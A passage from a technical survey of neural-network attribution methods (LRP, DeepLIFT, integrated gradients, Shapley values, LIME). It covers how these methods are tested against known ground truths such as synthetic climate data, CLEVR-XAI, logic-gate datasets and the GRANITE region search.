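The reveal-cancel rule scores positive and negative changes separately. Each group's score is the average of its effect when added before the other group and its effect when added after. In the example, x2 lowers the output by 1 if x1 is already present and has no effect if it is not, which averages to −0.5. The scores are (2.5, −0.5), the same as the Shapley values for a reference of (0, 0).

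Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative signals to 0 each time the backward pass crosses a ReLU. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at the input (3, 1), the only signal that crosses the ReLU is positive, so the result is the plain gradient, (1, −1). The network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) also outputs 2 at (3, 1), and the two networks agree whenever x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0. In the second network, the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is −1, so guided backpropagation sets it to 0 and returns (1, 0).

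| Method, applied to ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, gradient times input, DeepLIFT rescale from zero | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| LRP-α1β0, deep Taylor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT reveal-cancel from zero | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | −1 | – |

### A known answer at every point on the map

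In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) tested such rules on a larger network, using an artificial climate problem. Each input is a world map of sea surface temperatures, given as deviations from normal at 458 grid points. They drew a million maps at random, with the same correlations between places as in real monthly observations. The target is a sum of 458 functions, one per grid point. Each function has straight pieces with five break points, equals 0 when the temperature is normal, and resembles the functions of neighbouring points.

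Every input therefore matters. With normal temperatures as the reference, the true contribution of a grid point is the value of its own function. The researchers trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps. On the other 100,000, it explained over 99% of the variance in the target, compared with 65% for a linear model. They then correlated each method's scores with the true contributions across the map.

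LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion of single grid points all reached an average correlation of about 0.8. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were near 0, as expected, because they estimate sensitivities and were compared with contributions. The similar scores of the first four methods suggest that the network itself causes part of the remaining gap from a perfect correlation. Temperatures at neighbouring points are correlated, so a network can rely more on one point and less on the next and still predict well.

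LRP-α1β0 and deep Taylor did not preserve the sign of the inputs' contributions. When the network's output was positive, all their scores were zero or positive. In one such example, they marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when it actually lowered it. When the output was negative, LRP-α1β0 gave only zero or negative scores, and deep Taylor gave no scores because it is not defined for negative outputs. In the positive example, their scores had a correlation of about 0.58 even with the absolute values of the true contributions.

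Under α1β0, every share is zero or positive, so each input inherits the sign of the output, which explains the uniform sign. The result for the Atlantic is more surprising, because in the deep network the rule assigned relevance to features that lower the output. A rule that uses only positive inputs might be expected to leave such features out, as it did when Mamalakis and colleagues applied it to a linear model.

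The α1β0 rule can give a positive score to an input that lowers the output, even in a network with only two hidden neurons. Let the output be ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3 · ReLU(x2), which equals x1 − 2 · x2 for positive inputs. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and LRP-0 gives the scores (3, −2). Under α1β0, the first hidden neuron receives all the relevance because the second one lowers the output. It then divides its relevance of 1 in the ratio 3 to 1, so the scores are (0.75, 0.25). The score for x2 is positive although x2 lowers the output by 2, because the rule keeps the path through which x2 adds 1 and drops the path through which it subtracts 3.

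In a second benchmark, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, 2022) used a convolutional network to classify images of 65 × 65 pixels containing square and circular frames by which kind of frame covers more area. The network classified more than 99% of 50,000 test images correctly. Relative to a blank image, pixels in the kind of frame that covers more area should get positive scores, and pixels in the other kind should get negative scores.

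In the examples examined, α1β0 and deep Taylor again gave every frame the same sign, and their correlation with the expected map was only 0.1 to 0.2. LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP reached 0.5 to 0.6, with the right signs but a lot of noise. A composite that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and α1β0 in the convolutional layers did best, at 0.8 to 0.9. The upper layers preserve the difference between the two kinds of frame, and the lower layers spread the relevance smoothly within each frame.

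This last result needs some caution because the expected map assumes that the network counts all the pixels of a frame equally. A network that recognised squares by their corners could be just as accurate, and a smooth map would then score better than it should.

Mamalakis and colleagues also subtracted 1 from every pixel, which set the frames to 0, and adjusted the biases in the first layer so that all predictions stayed the same. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and most LRP rules then assigned no relevance to the body of each frame and mostly highlighted its edges. Deep SHAP and a version of the composite with a flat rule in the lowest layers were unaffected. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, whatever their values, which makes the map coarser.

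### Credit on the right object

LRP-α1β0 looks much better in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). The paper uses 10,000 computer-drawn images, each showing three to ten solid shapes on a grey surface. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer to each of the 39,761 simple questions depends on one object, and the correct map is the outline of that object. The network, trained on the original CLEVR data, answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

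Each map's score, called mass accuracy, was the share of its total credit that fell inside the outline. Each method was represented by the best of several variants. The best LRP variant, which used α1β0 in all hidden layers and a special rule for the input layer, placed 85% of its credit on the right object. Using α1β0 in every layer placed 80% there. LRP-ε in every layer did very badly, although other researchers had found that it worked well on text.

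| Method | Sea temperatures, correlation with true contributions | Frames, correlation with expected map | CLEVR-XAI, credit on the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 or LRP-ε in every layer | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | Very poor |
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 0.58 with unsigned truth, one example | 0.1–0.2 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.71 |
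| Gradient | 0 | – | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | – | – | 0.58 |

The contrast arises mainly because the two tests use different kinds of ground truth. CLEVR-XAI images are full of distractors, and the test checks only whether a method assigns relevance to the right places. The researchers converted the scores for each pixel's three colours into a single positive number, so a method is not penalised for getting a sign wrong. In the sea temperature data, every input contributes to the output, and the test checks the size and sign of each contribution.

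In the small example, which set of scores does better depends on the test. Suppose x1 is the object in the question and x2 belongs to the background. If credit is measured by squared scores, (2, 0) puts 100% of it on the object and (3, −1) puts 90% there. If the scores are instead judged against the effect of setting x2 to 0, only (3, −1) is correct for x2.

Results also depend on which variant of a method is used. Integrated gradients placed only 27% of its credit on the right object when the reference was a black image, but 71% when the reference was the average colours of the training images. Arras and colleagues chose the variants using the same known answers they used for scoring, so the figures show what each method can achieve with good settings.

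The network may not have used exactly the outline, since a shadow can also reveal a shape. But an object's colour appears only on the object, and for colour questions the best variant of LRP still placed 87% of its credit there. The results are therefore good evidence that these maps highlight the right object, but they don't show how the maps divide credit among features that all matter.

### Random weights and the replies

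Before these benchmarks, most arguments about backward rules relied on changing the network. Adebayo and colleagues ran the random-weight test, which guided backpropagation failed, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels and did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

Methods that multiply by the input had a different problem. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient in gradient × input with random numbers, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially when most pixels were 0. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity between maps to multiplying by the input, but found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

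Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the criticism to deep Taylor, the α1β0 and α2β1 versions of LRP, and several other methods. On one photograph, α1β0 produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also found a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues used for guided backpropagation. The bug had kept the maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. After it was fixed, the maps still did not depend on the later layers.

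They attribute the failure to convergence. Suppose two neurons in an upper layer represent "cat" and "dog", and both pass relevance to the same two neurons below. If all the relevance starts at "cat", the lower neurons get shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and if it starts at "dog", they get 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between the two cases in the first neuron's share has shrunk from 1 to 0.3. After another layer with the same proportions it is 0.09, and after five layers in total it is about 0.002. By then the map is nearly the same for either class.

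The shrinkage happens because the shares are never negative. With LRP-0, one neuron might pass on shares of 1.5 and −0.5 and the other −0.5 and 1.5, which would double the gap at each layer. This growth preserves the difference between classes but can also make maps noisy. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its rule for weighted sums lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. The composite rule avoids it only partly. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Sixt and colleagues found that the network's upper layers could change the strength of whole regions but not the details highlighted within them.

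One early remedy, from *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), uses the scores for all labels instead of just the chosen one and removes features that do not favour the chosen label over the others. With this change, both gradient times input and LRP passed the randomisation tests.

Yona and Greenfeld questioned the tests. Besides the tasks described earlier, they trained a network to detect whether a digit's bottom half was missing. On ordinary digits, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one, so the method responds to the weights when the task requires an unusual representation.

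Arras and colleagues replied that guided backpropagation and LRP were among their best methods, while Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests, was the worst. They doubt that convergence matters much in a 12-layer network like theirs. But the question enters their network just above the convolutional layers, with seven more layers before the answer. A map could change with the question and still not reflect most of the computation after that point, so their result does not refute the convergence argument.

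Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, made the most detailed defence in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that the usual similarity measure is lowest when two maps are unrelated, so a method that returned random noise would score almost perfectly on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

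They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, such as one in a patch of still lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the originals, so the explanations should also be similar. When they covered image regions with blurred copies in the order each method ranked them, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

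This defence weakens the test as a way of ranking methods. It explains why an ignored pixel should keep a low score, but not why the maps for a cat and a dog should be the same. The loss of sign in both of Mamalakis's benchmarks is a separate failure of α1β0. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps of this kind represent the input information used in a decision rather than score the inputs. If so, they can help someone find a region, as in CLEVR-XAI, but should not be used as contributions.

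### Products inside transformers

The rules above cover only sums with fixed weights, so they don't cover the attention layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models. These layers mix information from different words using weights that the network also computes from the words, so they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

When an attention weight g of 2 multiplies a word's value v of 3, the output is 6. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Treating g as a constant assigns all 6 to v, and splitting the relevance evenly assigns 3 to each factor. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that conservative propagation (2022) treats attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values, while AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance into the calculation of the attention weights. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) divides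 relevance evenly between factors.

The name LRP is therefore even less informative about a transformer's heatmap than about an image network's. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the network's other main blocks. *Revisiting LRP* also proves that, in transformers that add information about each word's position to the input, the relevance of the words alone does not add up to the output, so it includes the relevance of the positions as well.

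When researchers have no known answer to check against, they can choose among these rules by masking inputs. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this for three transformers that process data on gene activity in cells. For each transformer, the study ranked genes by relevance, masked them in other cells, and kept the combination of rules that did best. The chosen rules predict the effect of masking well, but they may not divide credit correctly between an attention weight and a value. Checking this directly would require a transformer with a known answer, such as the BERT models that Bastings and colleagues trained on planted words. In their two-word shortcuts, one word determines whether another counts, so a rule that holds the attention weights constant might miss the first word.

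## Redundant and interacting inputs

Koenen and Wright's synthetic outcomes were sums of one term per feature, so each feature had its own share of the output. When features interact, part of the output depends on several of them jointly, and every attribution method needs some rule for dividing that part among them. The methods can disagree with only two interacting features, even when both matter, the model is a known formula and every method uses the same reference value.

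### AND, OR and XOR by hand

Suppose a safe opens only if two keys both turn (AND). An alarm sounds if at least one of two smoke detectors goes off (OR). The lamp with two switches from earlier is on if exactly one of them is up (XOR, or "exclusive or"). Each input is 0 or 1. Gradients also need values in between, which these formulas supply:

AND = x1 · x2

OR = x1 + x2 − x1 · x2

XOR = x1 + x2 − 2 · x1 · x2

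We explain the input (1, 1) relative to the reference (0, 0), where all three outputs are 0. At (1, 1) the safe is open, the alarm is sounding and the lamp is off, so the outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The two inputs play the same role in each formula and always get equal scores, so we only need to work out the score of x1.

The gradient of the output with respect to x1 is x2 for AND, 1 − x2 for OR and 1 − 2 · x2 for XOR. With x2 = 1, the gradients are 1, 0 and −1. Gradient times input gives the same scores because x1 is also 1.

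Occlusion sets x1 to 0 and leaves x2 at 1. The safe closes, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The alarm keeps sounding, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The lamp comes on, so the score is 0 − 1 = −1. These scores equal the gradients because each formula is linear in x1 when x2 is fixed.

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which both inputs equal α. The slopes are α, 1 − α and 1 − 2α, which average 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as α goes from 0 to 1.

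The Shapley value averages the effect of x1 over the two possible orders. If x1 comes first, it changes the output by 0, 1 and 1. If it comes second, it changes the output by 1, 0 and −1. The averages are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

| Rule | Output at (1, 1) | Effect of x1 if added first | Integrated gradients and Shapley value | Gradient and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
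| OR | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The occlusion scores for the two keys add up to 2, although the output is only 1, because each key gets credit for the whole joint effect. The scores for the two detectors add up to 0, because removing either one has no effect while the other is still present.

### What a zero means

When two smoke detectors both detect smoke and either one can sound the alarm, they are redundant. Occlusion gives each a score of 0 because the alarm would still sound without it. Removing both would silence the alarm, so the pair accounts for the whole output. Someone who looked only at inputs with nonzero scores would miss both detectors.

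Integrated gradients gives each lamp switch 0 for a different reason. The lamp is off with both switches up, just as it is with both down, so there is no difference in output to divide between the switches. Along the path, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0, so the positive slopes in the first half cancel the negative ones in the second. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, a score of 0 from integrated gradients therefore does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

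This zero depends on the reference. If each switch is up half the time and the reference is the average over the data, the average output is 0.5. The expected output stays at 0.5 when one switch's position is known and falls to 0 when both are known, so each switch's Shapley value is −0.25.

A third kind of zero score appears when only the first key turns, so that the input to AND is (1, 0). Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (0, 0), because turning the first key alone does not open the safe and the second key is already at its reference value. The safe stays shut because the second key has not turned, and the gradient does identify that key, with scores of (0, 1).

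### Two methods that agree by coincidence

Integrated gradients and Shapley values match in all three examples because both split the product x1 · x2 evenly. They differ on the model x1 + x1 · x2², an example from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives a third of the joint term to x1 and two thirds to x2, because x2 is squared. The Shapley value gives half to each. At (1, 1) the output is 2, and the scores are (1.33, 0.67) from integrated gradients and (1.5, 0.5) from Shapley values. Gradient times input gives (2, 2), which adds up to twice the output.

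If x2 can only be 0 or 1, then x2² equals x2, so x1 + x1 · x2² and x1 + x1 · x2 agree on every possible input. Integrated gradients still gives them different scores, because it uses gradients at values between 0 and 1. The plain gradient also depends on the formula. XOR can be written as x1 + x2 − 2 · x1 · x2 or as (x1 − x2)². Both are correct on all four inputs, but at (1, 1) the first has gradient (−1, −1) and the second has gradient (0, 0). A network that has learned XOR perfectly may follow either formula between those inputs, or neither.

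### Early tests with logical rules

Logical rules were still appealing for testing because every combination of inputs fits in a small table. In 2020, Tritscher, Ring and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on rules built from AND, OR and XOR. Their data, available in the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, lists each of the 4,096 combinations of 12 true-or-false features once. The label depends only on the first few columns, such as the first two for XOR, so the rest are distractors.

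The University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) used networks trained to 100% accuracy and counted a feature as relevant if changing it changed the result. In "true AND false", for example, only the false input is relevant. Many of the explanation methods failed even on plain XOR. On rules without XOR, their performance fell steadily as the rules became more complex.

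Decisiveness is a problematic measure of an input's importance when inputs are redundant. In "true OR true", changing either input alone leaves the result true, so neither is decisive. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) argue in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* that both still matter.

They also repeated the experiment and counted how often a method's top features were exactly the relevant ones. A sampling estimate of Shapley values succeeded in 88% of cases for AND and 69% for XOR. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values by regression, succeeded in 7% and 2%. The gap therefore probably comes from the estimation, and the researchers ran the standard tools at their default settings.

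*Explainable AI for Classification using Probabilistic Logic Inference* (2020) describes another test, which had no distractors. Each dataset was built around a known string, the seed, and any position in the string could be decisive. SHAP's accuracy in recovering the positions that matched the seed ranged from 0.856 to 1 across datasets.

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu used SHAP and LIME to explain why a classifier had labelled 3,916 mushrooms from a real dataset as poisonous. The two methods named different top features for 1,527 of the mushrooms and differed on the top two for 2,744. To find out which method was right, they generated strings from a grammar, a set of rules for building strings from blocks. A string is positive if one block occurs more often than a set threshold, and the copies of that block are the correct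 explanation.

With a threshold of two, 11000000 is positive because it contains the block 00 three times, and its explanation is the last six digits. Yalcin and colleagues call an explanation correct if every string with the same digits in those positions is also positive. A correct explanation is therefore a sufficient set, but not necessarily the smallest one. The string 00000000 contains four copies of the block, and the dataset lists all eight digits as the explanation, although any three copies would be enough.

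SHAP recovered the listed digits better than LIME throughout, by an average of 37% in the main experiment, and both got worse as the grammars gained more rules. But the classifiers, which were random forests (averages of many decision trees), also got worse on the larger grammars. Across the datasets, the correlation with the classifier's accuracy was 0.62 for SHAP's accuracy and 0.46 for LIME's. Some of the apparent errors may therefore accurately describe what an imperfect classifier had learned.

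### The ANDOR experiments

Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that Yalcin and colleagues captured the logic of the data but not of the models, and that Tritscher and colleagues mishandled redundant information. Their own framework, ANDOR, keeps the small logical tables but accepts any of several explanations when inputs are redundant.

The smallest ANDOR dataset has eight inputs. Two feed an AND gate, two an OR gate and two an XOR gate, and a final gate combines the three results. The last two inputs are connected to nothing. They are included to show how each method scores an uninformative input, since a score of 0 does not have that meaning for every method.

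*Saliency Methods are Encoders* describes the first round of experiments, which used three kinds of final gate and datasets of 256, 4,096 and 65,536 examples. In the largest dataset, each input is −1, −0.333, 0.333 or 1. Only −0.333 and 1 count as true, so a network cannot simply treat larger numbers as "more true".

Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these datasets and applied 12 attribution methods, including four versions of LRP, three methods from the Grad-CAM family, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. They trained 33,600 networks in total, including extra ones trained on masked data. Their analysis focuses on 233 original networks that made no errors on held-out examples.

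They state what they think people expect of a saliency map:

- An input with a higher score is more relevant to the network's decision than an input with a lower score.
- If two inputs carry the same information, the map marks at least one of them as relevant.
- Independent inputs that contribute nothing to the output do not affect the ranking.
- An uninformative input never scores higher than an input that the answer needs.
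- If someone removes the lowest-scoring inputs first, the remaining ones still determine the answer for as long as possible.

They caution that the make-up of the dataset, or the pattern left by masking, can also reveal the class, so they balanced the classes in training.

An input is "needed" if it belongs to one of the smallest sets of inputs that determine the answer. If an AND gate is true, all its inputs are needed, and if it is false, any one false input is enough. If an OR gate is false, all its inputs are needed, and if it is true, any one true input is enough. If an XOR gate is true, all its inputs are needed. If it is false, any two true inputs are enough, but if no inputs are true, all of them are needed.

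Every method violated the expectation about uninformative inputs. The first paper shows how often this happened, but only in charts. The follow-up extended the experiments to 21 datasets, 14 methods and 404,880 networks, and it gives averages. The table below lists them for eight of the methods. The second column is the share of examples in which a needed input scored below the highest-scoring uninformative one. The last two columns, in percentage points, are from a separate test explained below.

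| Method | Needed input below an uninformative one | Retrained network's lead over logic | Lead over logic with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 24.6% | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 26.8% | 41.2 | 14.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 27.3% | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Feature permutation | 31.6% | 40.4 | 3.5 |
| LRP, classic version | 38.9% | 32.4 | 10.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 40.4% | 38.7 | 16.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.4% | 52.2 | 20.8 |
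| Grad-CAM++ | 52.6% | 53.8 | 20.4 |

These figures use the most favorable treatment of negative scores for each method. Because methods differ in what a negative score means, the researchers tried leaving it negative, setting it to 0 and dropping the sign, and kept whichever gave the fewest violations. The test is strict, however. If scores were random, a single needed input would score below the higher of two uninformative ones in two examples out of three. The better methods therefore do much better than chance, though they are still wrong in about one example in four.

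All methods had trouble with XOR gates. Most also did worse when the answer depended on several inputs together than when the inputs were redundant. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which did worse on redundant inputs.

### Scores that give away the class

For the other test, Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring uninformative one and trained a new network on what was left. They compared its accuracy with what could be deduced from the visible inputs. For instance, if one input to an AND gate is true and the other is masked, the gate's output cannot be deduced. The new networks were more accurate than deduction alone, by 22 points for integrated gradients and 54 for Grad-CAM++.

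Part of this lead comes from sensible guessing, since an AND gate with two blanks is more likely to be false than true. The lead shrank but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for such guesses. In 6% to 31% of cases, depending on the method, the new network put examples into different classes even though all their informative inputs looked the same after masking. It must have used the supposedly uninformative inputs, including whether they were masked, to tell the classes apart. In the hardest of the first datasets, which had four-valued inputs and a final XOR gate, every method leaked information in this way.

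Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the methods encode the class in the order of the scores, so a reader cannot treat the size of a score as a measure of relevance. Their data support this as a warning about retraining tests, where a network can classify masked data accurately either because the method kept the right inputs or because the mask itself reveals the class.

Leakage doesn't necessarily make the scores wrong, however. Occlusion from a reference of 0 correctly gives the two keys (1, 1) when the safe opens and (0, 0) in all three cases where it stays shut. If someone then masks every input with a score of 0, two blanks always mean "shut", and a new network will quickly learn this. A method that explains a particular output uses that output, so we should expect its scores to contain some trace of the class.

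### Are the smallest sufficient sets a fair standard?

None of the 12 methods is guaranteed to find the smallest set of inputs that determines the answer. For example, if two true inputs feed an OR gate, feature permutation should give both a score of 0, because replacing either one alone doesn't change the output. But under ANDOR, at least one of them should stand out.

The standard can also penalise a method for describing the network correctly. Suppose the final OR gate takes its inputs from an AND gate with two true inputs and an OR gate with one. Either the single true input to the OR gate or the two inputs to the AND gate are enough to settle the answer. The formal definition counts only the smallest set, so if the network relied on the AND gate, a map that showed this would fail.

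The yardstick has a similar weakness, because a network can classify every example correctly while its raw output still changes slightly with inputs that don't affect the correct label. A small score for such an input is then accurate. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this and say that a cleaner test would need networks whose output has no error, which are very hard to produce.

They defend the test by arguing that people treat the top of a heatmap as the list of inputs the model needed, whatever the methods guarantee, and that an explanation that fails on a handful of logic gates is unlikely to be reliable on harder tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the test as a check on readers' habits, since anyone who reads heatmaps that way will often be misled, even with the best of these methods. But the percentages are not error rates for the methods, because they count correct answers to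 other questions along with faulty calculations.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues propose a standard that does not require choosing between redundant inputs. An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must be changed, without altering the output, before changing this input alters it. Each key of the open safe has a responsibility of 1, since turning it back closes the safe. Each sounding detector has 1/2, because the other one must fall silent first. Each lamp switch has 1. These numbers match the size of the occlusion scores for AND and XOR, and the Shapley values for OR.

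They compared attribution methods against this standard on random formulas of 3 to 10 variables, using networks with 100% accuracy. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of scores distribute credit identically. On ten-variable formulas that could include NOT and XOR, the divergence was 0.105 for integrated gradients, 0.122 for the gradient, 0.269 for sampled Shapley values and 0.342 for gradient times input. On formulas with only AND and OR, it fell to 0.075 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for Shapley values.

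The researchers' own method, B-ReX, did best, with 0.072 and 0.046. It was designed to approximate responsibility, so it had the same advantage that occlusion has when the ground truth comes from removing parts. Definitions also partly explain the poor result for Shapley values, which allow positive and negative effects to cancel, while responsibility does not.

### Separating interactions from masking

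*GRANITE* explains the columns of the AND, OR and XOR table as versions of a single choice. A "pure" effect is what a feature does when added alone. A "full" effect is what it does when all the others are already present, as in occlusion. A "partial" effect is the Shapley value, which lies between them. With two features, the interaction is

Δ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. The pure effect includes none of it, the partial effect half and the full effect all of it. For XOR, the three effects are therefore 1, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 2 = −1, as in the table. The interaction is positive when each input depends on the other to have an effect and negative when the inputs are redundant, which is why occlusion scores the keys above their Shapley values and the detectors below theirs.

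*GRANITE* proves that, for any number of features, if two methods of this kind remove features in the same way, their scores for a feature differ by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it.

The other source of disagreement is masking, the way a method removes a feature. Suppose that in the recorded data both keys turn half the time and neither turns otherwise. When both have turned, setting one key to 0 closes the safe, so the full effect is 1. If the method instead fills in the missing key with a typical value given the other key, the safe stays open and the full effect is 0. The rule is still AND, but the keys are redundant in this data because each one can be inferred from the other.

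These two choices do not explain every disagreement in this section. Integrated gradients and Shapley values use the same reference for x1 + x1 · x2², yet they divide the joint term differently because integrated gradients depends on the model's behavior between the corners. *GRANITE* has no category for this difference, since its definitions use only the model's outputs with features kept or removed.

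The paper proposes looking for regions of the data in which the methods agree. In its example model, 3 · x1 · x2 + x3 + 2 · x4, x2 is always −1 or 1. The joint term is 3 · x1 among examples with x2 = 1 and −3 · x1 among those with x2 = −1, so pure, partial and full effects coincide within each group. Splitting on x3 removes the disagreement about x4 in the same way, because x4 depends on x3 and x3 no longer varies within each group.

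The search works like growing a decision tree. At each step, it tries a limited number of cut points for every feature, measures how far two kinds of explanation differ in each resulting half, and keeps the cut that leaves them closest. It stops at a set depth or when a region would have too few examples, then removes the cuts that reduced the disagreement only a little. To reduce disagreement about interactions, it compares only the two extremes, pure and full effects. This takes less computation than calculating Shapley values, and bringing the extremes closer together also brings the Shapley value closer to both.

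The researchers tested it on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. In a model with ten features, the working-day feature mattered only through interactions. Rentals peaked in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so splitting on this feature removed much of the disagreement about the hour. The table shows the disagreement remaining on test data for a boosted decision tree model, as a percentage of the disagreement without a split.

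| Methods compared | Source of disagreement | 1 level of splits | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects on single predictions | Interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Pure and full importance over the dataset | Interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Average and typical values, single predictions | Masking | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Average and typical values, importance over the dataset | Masking | 26% | 6% | 3% |

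Neural networks and random forests gave similar results. Three levels of splits mean up to eight regions, each with its own explanation.

The methods now agree, but their scores depend on which switch is used to split the data, as the lamp example shows. Among the examples in which the second switch is up, the lamp is on exactly when the first is down. With both switches up, every method now gives the first switch −0.5 and the second 0, because the second never varies within the region. Splitting on the first switch instead would give it 0 and the second −0.5. Both splits remove the disagreement equally well, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them, but they rank the switches in opposite orders. The role of the switch used for the split appears only in the description of the region, so a reader who looks only at the scores will overlook it.

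Another option is to score the interactions themselves. The lamp with both switches up then gets a score of 1 for each switch and −2 for the pair. These scores add up to the output of 0 and describe the rule completely. *GRANITE* can leave interactions between pairs of inputs in place and split the data only to remove interactions among three or more. For the bicycles, this meant a single split between working and non-working days, with the joint effect of hour and temperature shown separately in each region.

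Scoring pairs of inputs is not always enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) considers XOR with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing any one or two of the inputs leaves the chance that the output is 1 at one half, so all single and pairwise effects are 0 and the entire signal lies in the interaction of the three. Schwenke and Atzmueller likewise conclude that explaining an XOR of n inputs requires scores for groups of n inputs. The number of possible groups doubles with every added input, so complete lists soon become too long to read.

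The region search also has difficulty when effects change smoothly, as acknowledged in the paper that proposes it. For the product of two independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, eight equal regions reduce the squared disagreement between pure and full effects to 1/64 of its original size, but they leave the reader with eight explanations of a single multiplication.

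## Removing and grouping inputs

Unlike a pair of smoke detectors, images have no obvious features and no obvious "off" state. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, a single pixel rarely matters, and removing one means replacing it with another colour. An attribution method for images has to define which pixels count as one feature and what replaces them, and the default settings of its software usually determine both.

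*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 attribution methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the changes. The researchers mixed these choices to build more than 60 new methods.

### Four methods, step by step

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* measures occlusion by sliding a grey square across a picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. Covering a region can also raise the probability, which gives that region a negative score. The user chooses the square's size, step and colour. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, while a large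 one cannot show which of the covered parts mattered.

LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model with one on/off variable per superpixel, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues keep only a limited number of superpixels, such as ten, so the others get no score. With the default settings that *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports, LIME uses 50 superpixels and tries 1,000 of the more than 10^15 possible combinations.

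LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. It also cannot explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole picture, because no set of superpixels can account for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia photographs as "retro". The weights can be negative, but software may show only the positive ones, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in their image example.

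KernelSHAP can use the same superpixels and the same grey, but it weights the copies differently. If there are M superpixels and s of them are visible, the weight of the copy is

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s superpixels out of M. With four superpixels, copies with one or three visible get a weight of 0.25 and copies with two get 0.125. The original and the fully masked picture get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between their outputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty on the number of superpixels, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

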